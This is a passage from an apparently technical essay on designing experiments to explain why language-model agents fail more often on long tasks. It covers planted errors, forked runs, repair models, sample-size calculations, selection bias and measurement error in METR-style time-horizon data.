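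Without step-by-step reasoning, all but the smallest models got almost every first turn right. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. That requires an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn, so the hazard must rise after the first turn.

Part of the rise may come from the arithmetic getting harder. The total starts at zero, so the first turn needs only a lookup, but by turn 100 the total is typically several hundred above or below zero. Sinha and colleagues also tested the operations separately. Models remained almost perfect at lookups alone and at adding pairs of numbers, but slowly got worse at keeping a running total of numbers they received directly. This identifies the running total as a weak point, but doesn't separate the effect of more turns from the effect of a larger total.

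Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, varied the length of a single answer instead. They asked five language models to apply a simple operation throughout a string, for example replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole string was right. In all 19 combinations of model and task, success fell more steeply than an exponential. One of the curves they fitted was

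$$S(N) = \exp\!\big(-\beta_0 N\alpha^{N-1}\big),$$

where $N$ is the length of the string and $\alpha = 1$ would mean a constant hazard. Their estimates of $\alpha$ ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Three other steep curves fitted about as well, so the data establish the steepness but not the formula.

Hou and colleagues infer that errors at different positions are correlated. But independent errors would produce the same curve if their rate increased with $N$, and correlation that arises because some runs are better than others would make success fall more slowly. The steep fall suggests either that the hazard rises along the string or that longer strings are harder from the first letter.

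Scoring individual letters would distinguish these explanations. With $\beta_0 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.02$, a model gets 88% of 50-letter strings and 49% of 100-letter strings completely right. If the hazard rises along the string, the first half of a 100-letter string should be correct 88% of the time, as often as a whole 50-letter string. If the hazard is the same at every letter of a long string, the first half should be correct only 70% of the time. One complication is that Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt, so a model working on a long string also had nine other long strings to process.

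Tasks closer to real work are harder to lengthen without also changing the difficulty of each step. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built families of tasks for websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by combining several independent tasks into one. The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet dropped sharply beyond a certain length level in every setting, though that level varied. Each level includes every task from the level below plus some new, longer ones. Since the new tasks may also be harder per step, the drop doesn't establish that the hazard rises.

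Combined tasks allow a stricter comparison. An agent that completes each of three tasks 90% of the time separately should complete the combination about 73% of the time, if failures are independent and the tasks don't interfere. A lower rate would mean that doing the tasks together makes them harder, possibly because the hazard rises or because the agent has to do extra work to coordinate them, such as checking that the second task hasn't undone the first.

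Longer tasks usually give agents more text to read, and Mittal tried to separate the effects of length and text. With the same number of operations, agents did worse with a shortened history than with the full one. Success fell by 0.69 logits with each doubling of length when the history was shortened, compared with 0.44 when it was complete. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, rather than the amount of text. But shortening the history may have removed information that the agents needed. In Sinha and colleagues' task, where a model needs to remember only the latest total, keeping only the most recent turns improved accuracy.

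### Planting errors in the history

Logs of real runs often show failures following failures. SWE-agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that task difficulty may partly explain such links, and difficulty could explain the whole difference here. Suppose the agent can't do 9.5% of edits and eventually gets all the others right, but fails 14% of those on the first try. Then 90.5% of all edits eventually succeed, compared with 57% of those that fail at first, even though no failure affects any later attempt.

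Injecting the errors removes this ambiguity, because the experimenter decides which runs contain them. Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories for the running-total task in which a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if that previous total was wrong.

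Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but still got worse as the errors increased.

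When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every previous answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to reach correct answers rather than produce the most likely continuation of the text. It may also have helped that the software deleted their reasoning after each turn and that they didn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy, but the experimenters had to write artificial reasoning as well as artificial answers for that test.

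However, self-conditioning doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B so rarely gets through 15 turns, because a run fails that test at its first mistake. The error-free histories are more relevant, because a model's error rate at turn 100 after 99 correct answers is the hazard at turn 100, provided the artificial history resembles one the model would have written. With these histories, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is evidence that the hazard rises even without earlier mistakes.

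Serval planted a different kind of error by adding 10 to the model's count at about step 100 of the ledger task and letting the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number. Serval scored each later count as wrong, but under Sinha and colleagues' rule each would have been right, because the model correctly added one to the number before it. The scoring rule can therefore determine whether one error seems to cause many.

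In another set of runs with the same planted error, Serval stated the true count before every later message. All 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In runs that also contained irrelevant text, Serval gave one reminder after the first counting error. Of the 15 runs with an error, four returned to the correct count and kept it to the end, four recovered but later went wrong again, and five never recovered. One recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to tell.

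### Changing the order of the steps

The ledger task also required the model to flag any record whose code had appeared before. The hazard for this part rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second half, and results on another machine were nearly the same. To check whether earlier mistakes explained the rise, Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. On the first machine, 3 errors occurred in 2,682 such steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 afterwards. The hazard therefore still rose without earlier mistakes, but this result is based on very few errors.

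The later questions were harder, however. Some codes reappeared after 5 or 40 steps and others after 150 or 300, and a code can't reappear after 300 steps until the run is at least that long. When Serval compared only the short gaps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it got no worse at recognizing those repeats. But it wrongly flagged new codes as repeats 39 times in the second half, when it had many more codes to confuse them with, compared with once in the first. The design doesn't separate the effects of time, text length and the number of codes.

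Changing the order of steps can separate the effect of position from that of difficulty. Suppose an agent has to write three unrelated functions, X, Y and Z. The table gives failure rates for three orders, assuming the experimenter corrects any mistake before the agent starts the next function, so that no runs drop out.

| Order | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
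| X, Y, Z | X: 4% | Y: 11% | Z: 18% |
| Y, Z, X | Y: 8% | Z: 15% | X: 10% |
| Z, X, Y | Z: 12% | X: 7% | Y: 14% |
| Average | 8% | 11% | 14% |

In the first order alone, the failure rate rises by 14 percentage points from the first function to the third. Averaged over the three orders, where every function appears once in each position, it rises by 6 points. The other 8 points arise because Z is harder than X.

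Y comes directly after X in two of these three orders, but X never comes directly after Y. If writing X made Y harder, the averages would mix that effect with the effect of position. Adding the three reversed orders balances the pairs, and the experimenter should assign all six orders at random.

The combined tasks of Wang and colleagues could suit this design because their parts are independent. A longer run would help with the ledger because Serval could compare repeats after a 150-step gap near step 200 with those near step 700. Reusing a small set of codes would keep the number of codes from growing as the run gets longer.

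### Forking a run at a checkpoint

Unlike repeated full runs, forking can distinguish process B from process C, because it keeps the plan the same. The experimenter stops a run partway through, copies the agent's history and environment, and lets the copies continue separately.

Suppose we fork runs that have completed five steps without an error. Under both processes, a single branch gets through step 10 without an error with probability 0.813. Under C, the result of one branch doesn't help to predict the other, so both succeed with probability $0.813^2 = 0.661$. Under B, 61.7% of the runs that reach this point have good plans and 38.3% have bad ones, and each branch keeps its run's plan. Both branches succeed with probability

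$$0.617\,(0.99)^{10} + 0.383\,(0.90)^{10} = 0.692,$$

since two branches of five steps require ten correct steps at the same reliability.

The difference between 0.692 and 0.661 is small and would take many forks to detect, but it grows if the branches run longer. If they continue for another 20 steps, both branches succeed 41.8% of the time under B and 30.4% under C.

Two branches of a fork share a task as well as a plan, so forks alone don't distinguish B from A, in which the tasks differ in difficulty. The experimenter also needs branches from different runs of the same task. The table gives the correlation between two continuations from step 5 to step 10.

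| | A: tasks differ | B: plans differ | C: hazard falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches of one run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Branches of different runs of the same task | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can also vary when they fork the run. Copies made before the agent has chosen a plan would behave like separate runs, whereas copies made just after would share the plan. If branches forked at one checkpoint are much more correlated than branches forked at an earlier one, something that happened between the two checkpoints has a lasting influence on the run.

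The method depends on good scoring and careful copying. If the agent makes an error at step 3 that the scoring misses, both branches inherit it and may fail together, which looks like the result of a bad plan. If the agent's choices are deterministic, the branches will be identical and comparing them will be uninformative. Some things can't be copied, and according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments, so these experiments belong in closed test environments.

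Some indirect evidence suggests that branches would share their faults. In 56 of the 95 failed runs in the same study, the annotator, a language model, judged that restoring the agent to an earlier state would have reproduced the fault, because the fault lay in a plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop. Forking the runs would test these judgements directly, but nobody restarted them, and the researchers had not yet compared the model's judgements with those of people using the same protocol.

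Forking also improves experiments with planted errors. If the experimenter plants an error in only one of two branches, both have the same task, plan and history up to that point, so a consistent difference between such pairs must come from the error. Serval's test of reminders was close to this design. Both versions of each run used the same records and nearly deterministic outputs, and they differed only after the planted error, when one version received reminders.

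### When agents repair their mistakes

Most of the calculations so far assume that a single error fails the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simple model in which agents can repair their errors. At each step, an agent with no unrepaired error makes one with probability $q$. An agent with an unrepaired error repairs it with probability $r$ or fails irreversibly with probability $b$.

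With $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, an agent that never repairs anything has an 11% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps. If it repairs errors with probability 0.25 per step, the chance rises to 64%. Once a run has been going for a while, its hazard of irreversible failure is roughly

$$q\,\frac{b}{b+r},$$

the rate at which errors appear times the share of them that end in failure. With repairs, this is about 0.5% per step instead of 3%.

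Repairs also make a rising or falling hazard harder to interpret. In this model a run can't fail irreversibly at its first step, because it has to pick up an error first, so the hazard starts at zero and rises towards 0.5%. If a task instead passes only when no error remains at the end, one-step tasks fail 3% of the time, but on long tasks each extra step lowers success by only about 0.5%. The same agent therefore seems to get worse under one scoring rule and better under the other, although $q$, $r$ and $b$ never change. When a task allows repairs, its log should record when each error appears and when the agent fixes it, so that an analyst can estimate the three probabilities separately.

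*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long runs fail mainly because agents don't find and undo their first error, not because they make too many errors. Under the formula, this seems to depend on the agent's current $r$. If an agent never repairs errors, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.05 halves its long-run hazard, as would halving the number of errors. If $r$ is already 0.25, it would have to rise to 0.55 to halve the hazard.

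How quickly an agent can repair an error also depends on when the error becomes visible. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, groups its tasks by how long an error stays hidden. Some errors appear at the next step and others only at the final check. An estimate of $r$ based only on success with quickly exposed errors would be too high for work in which errors appear late.

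The 95 annotated failures suggest that visible evidence of a mistake isn't enough to make agents correct it. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it, and none of their responses completely removed the error. However, the sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents repair their mistakes.

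### From artificial tasks to real ones

Artificial tasks make these experiments possible because every step has a known answer and the experimenter controls the difficulty. Real tasks often have several good plans, and an action that looks wrong at first may be a sensible test. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks.

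They also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). These estimates come from reading descriptions of failed runs, such as one where an agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. An agent that can't do a task at all might behave the same way, so the percentages don't measure how often one error caused another.

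The choice of language model also limits the results. Serval's main experiments used one compressed 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off, and the clearest evidence of self-conditioning also comes from models that weren't reasoning. Leading agents now reason before they act, so the kind of self-conditioning Sinha and colleagues measured may be weak in them. The effect of reasoning on the hazard before the first error is a separate question. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies a hazard of at most about 0.01% per number if the hazard was constant.

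Software projects with separate tests for each stage may be a good compromise. An experimenter could end the project after different stages, plant a known bug in one stage, change the order of independent stages, or copy the whole project between stages. The tests would show where each run first went wrong and whether the agent later fixed it, so nobody would need to judge every action.

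## Planning a study and avoiding false conclusions

Few studies need every experiment described so far. Someone deciding whether to let an agent retry failed tasks mainly needs to know how much the tasks differ, and a second run of each task can measure that. Someone deciding whether to review an agent's plans before it starts work needs to know whether plans matter, which takes step scores or forked runs. A sensible order of work is:

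1. Name the two causes to tell apart, and the decision that depends on the answer.
2. Choose the cheapest data in which the two causes would give different results.
3. Simulate all three causes on the planned tasks and runs, and put the simulated results through the intended analysis.
4. Collect the data and fit the model chosen in advance.
5. Check the fit against results that played no part in it.
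6. Report the answer with the data and assumptions behind it.

### Which data separate which causes

The last four rows of the table assume that the agent also runs each task more than once.

| Data | Uneven tasks, or another cause? | Varying plans, or a changing hazard? | Riskier later in the run, or harder throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per task, one agent | No | No | No |
| One run per task, many agents | Partly: finds only difficulty that agents share | No | No |
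| Repeated runs | Yes | No | No |
| One task at several lengths | Yes | No | Yes |
| Step logs up to the first error | Yes | No | Yes |
| Step logs that continue after errors | Yes | Yes, if errors don't cause more errors | Yes |
| Forked runs | Yes | Yes | No |

A second run is usually the easiest addition, because it needs no new tasks, graders or human times. Data from many agents may already be available if other groups have published their results, but they can't be used to identify a task that is unusually hard for one agent. A "yes" in the last column could mean either that the agent deteriorates or that the later steps are harder. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the order of the steps.

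Real agents probably combine all three causes, so most studies will need to estimate the size of each. The pure cases in the worked example are still useful for planning because they give definite numbers.

### How many tasks and forks

In the worked example, two runs of a 10-step task have a correlation of 0.33 if tasks differ (process A) and zero if only plans differ (B) or the hazard falls (C). Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For a correlation $r$, the number of pairs needed is approximately

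$$N = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{z}\right)^2 + 3, \qquad z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0.33$, $z$ is 0.343 and $N$ is about 70. So running 70 tasks twice each, for a total of 140 runs, should distinguish A from the other two.

The number of tasks a study needs depends heavily on task length. With 5-step tasks, the correlation is only 0.18 because the agent usually completes even the hard ones, and the study would need about 230 tasks. With 20-step tasks, the correlation is 0.49 and about 31 tasks are enough. Tasks that the agent completes about half the time are a good choice.

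To tell B from C, we can fork runs that have completed five steps without an error. If both branches continue to step 10, their correlation is 0.20 under B and zero under C, and detecting that difference requires about 190 forked pairs. Since 23% of runs have an error in the first five steps, we have to start about 250 runs. If the branches continue for 20 steps instead of five, the correlation under B rises to 0.46 and about 35 pairs are enough.

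These numbers hold only if the tasks are alike. If the tasks might differ, we have to show that branches of one run agree more than branches of different runs of the same task. This means comparing two estimated correlations, which takes about 380 pairs of each kind for the five-step branches.

Failing to find a correlation doesn't show that none exists. If 70 tasks gave an estimate of exactly zero, the 95% interval would still extend to about 0.24. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* (Shieh, 2021) describes the appropriate test. The researcher chooses a correlation small enough to ignore, then tests whether the true value is closer to zero than that. If the true correlation is zero, the test needs about 210 pairs to reach this conclusion with 80% power when the limit is 0.2, and about 850 when it is 0.1. Shieh shows that one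 common version of the test can never establish that a correlation is below 0.1 with fewer than 279 pairs.

### More tasks or more runs

Suppose a study has $N$ unrelated tasks with $R$ runs each. The variance of its average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{R}\right).$$

$\mathrm{Var}(p)$ comes from differences between tasks, and $E[p(1-p)]$ comes from chance differences between runs of the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them the data variance and the prediction variance. Extra runs per task reduce only the prediction variance's contribution to the variance of the average score, while extra tasks reduce both contributions.

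In process A, the variance is 0.077 between tasks and 0.157 within tasks. With 100 runs, testing 100 tasks once each gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Testing 50 tasks twice each gives 5.6, and testing 20 tasks five times each gives 7.4. Under B or C, the standard error is 4.8 however we divide the runs, because the tasks don't differ.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much results varied between problems and between runs of the same problem, for language models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. For the median model, two runs of the same problem had a correlation of 0.74, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed its confidence interval by only 14% compared with one run per problem. Treating all 495 runs as independent made the intervals for success on new problems about half as wide as they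 should have been.

More runs per task can still be worthwhile if new tasks are expensive. If adding a task costs $c$ times as much as a run, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise use of a fixed budget is

$$R^* = \sqrt{c\,\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}$$

runs per task. In their data the ratio under the root has a median of 0.34. A task that costs as much as 100 runs, perhaps because professionals have to write and time it, would then justify about six runs.

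The case for repeating tasks is stronger when the goal is to measure the correlation between runs. Running 35 tasks four times each takes the same 140 runs as running 70 tasks twice each, but gives 210 pairs of runs on the same task instead of 70. In the worked example, this raises the power from 80% to over 95% but makes the success rate less precise, increasing its standard error from 4.7 to 5.8 points. To measure both, researchers could run every task twice and a random subset more often.

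A small pilot helps to choose these numbers. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to estimate the correlation on the other half, and were off by about 0.1 on average.

Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. If a study takes $m$ tasks from each family and outcomes within a family have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the success rate is multiplied by about $1+(m-1)\rho$. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such forecasts on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The success rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates.

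The textbook formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow 2.8-fold, but on held-out problems it grew 3.5-fold. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the study with 100 templates had used a large share of those available. Once Qiu allowed for this, the pilot data predicted the growth almost exactly.

Published results can serve as a pilot study. Qiu used the SWE-bench Verified results of ten earlier agents to predict how much precision a typical new agent's score would lose if the tasks came from only a few software projects. For studies with at least two projects, the predictions were within 3% of the median result. Individual agents varied more, so a team should recalculate the correlation once it has its own data.

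### Simulating, fitting and checking

The formulas above treat one length and one cause at a time, but a real study has tasks of many lengths, families of different sizes and crashed runs. Simulation can include all of these. For each of the three causes, the researcher chooses values that reproduce the pilot's success rates, generates perhaps a thousand artificial datasets with the planned numbers of tasks and runs, and analyses each one exactly as planned. If the analysis gives the same answers under B and C, the design can't separate them and needs another kind of data. Learning this before running the full study saves a lot of time and money.

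The simulations should also include mixtures of causes, because a test that works when only the tasks differ may fail when plans also vary.

Zhao's simulations, based on the designs of METR's releases, give an idea of what one can detect with those data. The estimates of $1/k$ for a single agent had a standard deviation of about 0.2. An agent with a true value of 0.5, meaning a hazard that rises in proportion to time, would therefore have an interval wholly below 1 only about 70% of the time. With a true value of 0.8, the chance would be under 20%. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly eight times as many tasks.

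The score used to judge the model's fit has to depend on the cause in question, and scores based only on predicted success rates often don't. Nguyen and Fithian describe the full log-likelihood, which depends on the agreement between runs. It is the logarithm of the joint probability that a model assigns to all of the results. Calculating it on task families left out of the fit would test the assumed correlations as well as the average success rates.

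Predicting a specific quantity that wasn't used to fit the model also helps. For example, a model fitted to single runs and pairs of runs can predict how often three runs all succeed, and a model fitted to final scores can predict how many runs are still on track halfway through.

Researchers will usually want to try other exclusions and weightings. They should name the main analysis beforehand, or they may end up choosing the version with the most striking result.

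### The cost of settling the extremes

Weibull and log-logistic success curves differ most on very short tasks, where failures are rare, so telling them apart takes a lot of data. Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks at failure rates around 0.01%.

Tasks of moderate length take fewer resources to use. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the two curves in the earlier table predict failure rates of 3.8% and 1.8% on one-minute tasks. If one of those curves were exactly right, about 450 unrelated one-minute tasks would distinguish it from the other with 80% power. But knowing which curve fits wouldn't identify the cause of the decline, since any of the three causes can produce either curve.

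In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa gives a lower figure for a different goal, measuring a 99% horizon. He estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. One way to see why is that an agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass all 300 only 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence of a higher rate. If each band covered a fourfold range of lengths, spanning one second to 30 hours would take nine bands and 2,700 tasks, compared with 228 in METR's suite.

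Kwa also requires label noise, meaning wrong verdicts and unfair or broken tasks, to be well under 1%. With 300 tasks and a true failure rate of 1%, an evaluator expects three real failures, and three broken tasks could double the observed count. Task diversity matters because similar tasks may all omit the kind of problem that the agent fails on in actual use.

### Selecting runs and tasks by their results

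Collecting more data doesn't correct bias in which runs are repeated. Suppose researchers run each task once, then rerun only the failures to rule out software faults. Every task with two runs then has at least one failure, so no task can show two successes. The runs would look negatively correlated even if tasks differed as much as in process A. If the researchers replaced each failure with the second result, the measured success rate on 10-step tasks in process B would rise from 63% to 86%.

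Zhao calculates the effect of a subtler kind of selection, in which a task's difficulty affects whether it receives enough runs to enter the analysis. In his example the hazard is constant, so $1/k$ should be 1. The estimate rises to 1.14 if each task's chance of inclusion equals its chance of failure, and to 1.73 if it equals its chance of success. Both estimates wrongly suggest that the hazard falls, although other selection rules could have the opposite effect.

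Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids the problem. The decision to repeat a crashed run should depend on an error code, not on the score.

Benchmark designers sometimes drop tasks that all agents solve or none do, since these tasks don't help rank agents. In Zhao's simulations, this filter raised the estimate of $1/k$ by 0.15 to 0.32, while the error without it was between −0.02 and 0.01. The filter removes tasks on which repeated runs nearly always agree, so runs on the remaining tasks agree less often than runs on the full set. A constant hazard can then look like a falling one, and a true value of 0.5 can appear as 0.65 to 0.82, which hides much of the rise in hazard.

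Selection can also happen while people write the tasks. Kwa says that METR and most other benchmark developers mainly write tasks that agents can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. Nobody has measured how this affects estimates of $k$.

### Task mix, broken tasks and run limits

Short and long tasks often come from different sources. If the sources differ in difficulty, the success curve partly reflects the change in source. In two examples that Zhao calculates, the true value of $1/k$ is 0.5 within every source, but the pooled estimates are 0.70 and 0.32, so the bias can go either way. Including every source at every length and analysing each source separately helps to reveal this bias.

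A changing mix can also look like correlation within groups of tasks. Qiu divided a set of mathematics problems into 35 groups by subject and level, then drew all the problems from 12 groups at a time. The standard deviation was 2.9 times as large as in an ordinary sample, close to the 3.1 predicted by treating the groups as clusters. The extra variation came from the changing mix of subjects and levels rather than from a hidden influence shared by problems in a group. When every sample had the same mix, ordinary confidence intervals that ignored clustering covered the true score 99% of the time.

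Broken tasks raise the correlation between runs because they fail every time. Suppose a missing file makes 10% of the 10-step tasks in process B impossible. The success rate falls from 63% to 56%, and the correlation between two runs rises from zero to 0.14. Someone who concluded from this correlation that some tasks are too hard for the agent might look for a better agent, when the solution is to supply the file.

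Zhao's shift between the single-run and pass^2 curves is less sensitive to this error. If the same share of tasks is broken at every length, both curves drop by the same proportion and the horizontal distance between them doesn't change. But a logistic curve would fit them poorly, because it approaches 100% for very short tasks. If long tasks are broken more often than short ones, the distance becomes too small and the hazard can seem to rise.

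Limits on time or tokens can also make the hazard seem to rise. An agent with a 1% chance of failing at each step completes 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. If a limit stops 30% of the 100-step runs that would have succeeded, but none of the shorter ones, success on the longer tasks drops to 26%. A Weibull hazard with $k$ of about 1.4 would produce the same success rates, even though this agent's chance of failing at each step stays constant.

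In Zhou and colleagues' data, 7.3% of programs exceeded the time limit and another 0.9% exceeded the memory limit, and all of them counted as failures. The same program could pass on one submission and exceed a limit on another, which adds random variation between runs.

A survival analyst would treat a run stopped by the limit as *censored*, meaning it hadn't failed by then and its final outcome is unknown. This works only if the limit is no more likely to stop runs that were going badly than runs that were going well. Confused agents probably take longer, so this condition may often not hold. It's safer to record which runs reached a limit, then repeat a random sample of tasks with a higher limit.

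### Noise in human times

All methods that compare success across task lengths depend on the recorded human times. To measure the errors in these times, Barry assumed in a March note for METR that each successful attempt takes the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. From tasks that several people had completed, he estimated that the logarithm of this factor has a standard deviation of 0.78, so 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, as mentioned earlier. Averaging four successful attempts halves the standard deviation, so 80% of the averages fall within a factor of 1.65.

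For expert estimates, Barry used tasks that had both an estimate and successful timed attempts. The standard deviation was 1.05, which is why the factor of four is wider.

Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have positive errors, so many of them are probably shorter than recorded. This can inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. When Barry capped all task lengths at eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent agents fell by 10 to 15%.

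His other correction, mentioned earlier, uses a method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation:

1. Multiply the task lengths by random factors whose log variance is $\lambda$ times that of the errors already present. Create 200 noisy datasets for each value of $\lambda$.
2. Fit the time horizon to each dataset and describe the trend as $h_\lambda = h_0e^{c\lambda}$, where $h_0$ is the horizon with no added noise and $c$ is the rate of growth.
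3. Extend the trend to $\lambda = -1$, which corresponds to removing the original errors. The corrected horizon is $h_0e^{-c}$.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction brought the 50% horizon estimates from four curves, three logistic and one Weibull, closer together. The estimates ranged from about 8 to 12 hours before the correction and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it. The closer agreement is encouraging, but the estimates could still all be wrong in the same way, because all four corrections make the same assumption about the errors.

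Zhao explains why that assumption matters by distinguishing two kinds of error in recorded task times. In *classical* error, the recorded time is the true length plus an independent error on the logarithmic scale, as when one person works slowly. In *Berkson* error, the true length is the recorded time plus an independent error. This would happen if an expert labelled every task of a certain kind "two hours" and the true lengths varied around that figure.

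Classical error stretches the recorded scale. A task recorded as very long is, on average, shorter than its label, so two tasks one doubling apart on paper are less than one doubling apart in truth. If the logarithms of the true lengths have a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the average true difference is only

$$b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

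doublings for each recorded doubling. The estimated shift becomes $1/(kb)$ instead of $1/k$. In Zhao's example, errors as large as Barry's figure for single attempts raise the estimate by 5.8%, and errors as large as his figure for expert estimates raise it by 10.9%. A rising hazard therefore becomes slightly harder to detect.

With Berkson error, two tasks whose measured values are one doubling apart also have true values one doubling apart, on average. The errors blur the single-run and pass^2 curves equally, so the distance between the curves stays the same.

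SIMEX can't distinguish classical error from Berkson error, because added noise raises the estimated shift in both cases. Applied to Berkson error, it corrects for a bias that doesn't exist, and in Zhao's example the result is 5.5 to 9.9% too far from the original estimate. For the leading agents, SIMEX lowers the median $1/k$ from 0.52 to 0.43 in METR's newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older one. If the error is classical, the evidence for a rising hazard is somewhat stronger than it first appears. METR's data may well contain both kinds of error, since some times were measured and others are experts' estimates of what is typical.

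Neither kind of random error would make a constant hazard seem to rise, but a systematic error could. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and that the public data can't show whether they did. Their faster times would make long tasks look too short. If a task recorded as ten times as long as another were really 15 times as long, a true shift of one doubling would appear as 0.85 doublings. To explain Zhao's estimates of about 0.5, the task would have to be really 100 times as long.

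An error that affects every task equally matters less for separating the causes. According to METR, using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would make task times about 25% longer. If every task became 25% longer, every horizon would too, but the slope of the success curve and the shift between the curves wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the variation between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed their doubling time by less than 10%.

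For a new study, the best use of money is probably to time more people on the longest tasks, where METR has the fewest measurements. Having the same people attempt both short and long tasks would help separate the effects of skill and task length.

### What to publish

A table with one row per run lets other researchers repeat most of the analyses described here. Each row should give the agent's version, the task and its family, the start time, the outcome, and whether the run crashed or reached a limit. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, which let outside analysts test many explanations of its results. Zhao needed start times to compare runs from the same batch with runs from different batches, but only two of METR's three task collections have them.

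If some of the data is confidential, the numbers of successes and attempts on each task are still enough to estimate how often runs of the same task agree. Step logs should include whether scoring continued after the first error, and logs of forked runs should include which branches share a history.

The release should report human times in similar detail. It should include every attempt, successful or not, with an anonymous code for each person, and mark which times are expert estimates. Researchers could then account for failed attempts and check whether more skilled people worked on harder tasks.

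The report should state how the team chose the tasks, when it decided on the number of runs, what it excluded and how many analyses it tried. It should also list the assumptions behind the conclusion. For repeated runs, these include independence between runs of the same task, the same spread of difficulty at every length, and exclusions unrelated to the outcomes. Calling the result a change in the hazard *within* a task also requires the prefix assumption. Zhao prints such a list beside his results and says the data verify none of it.
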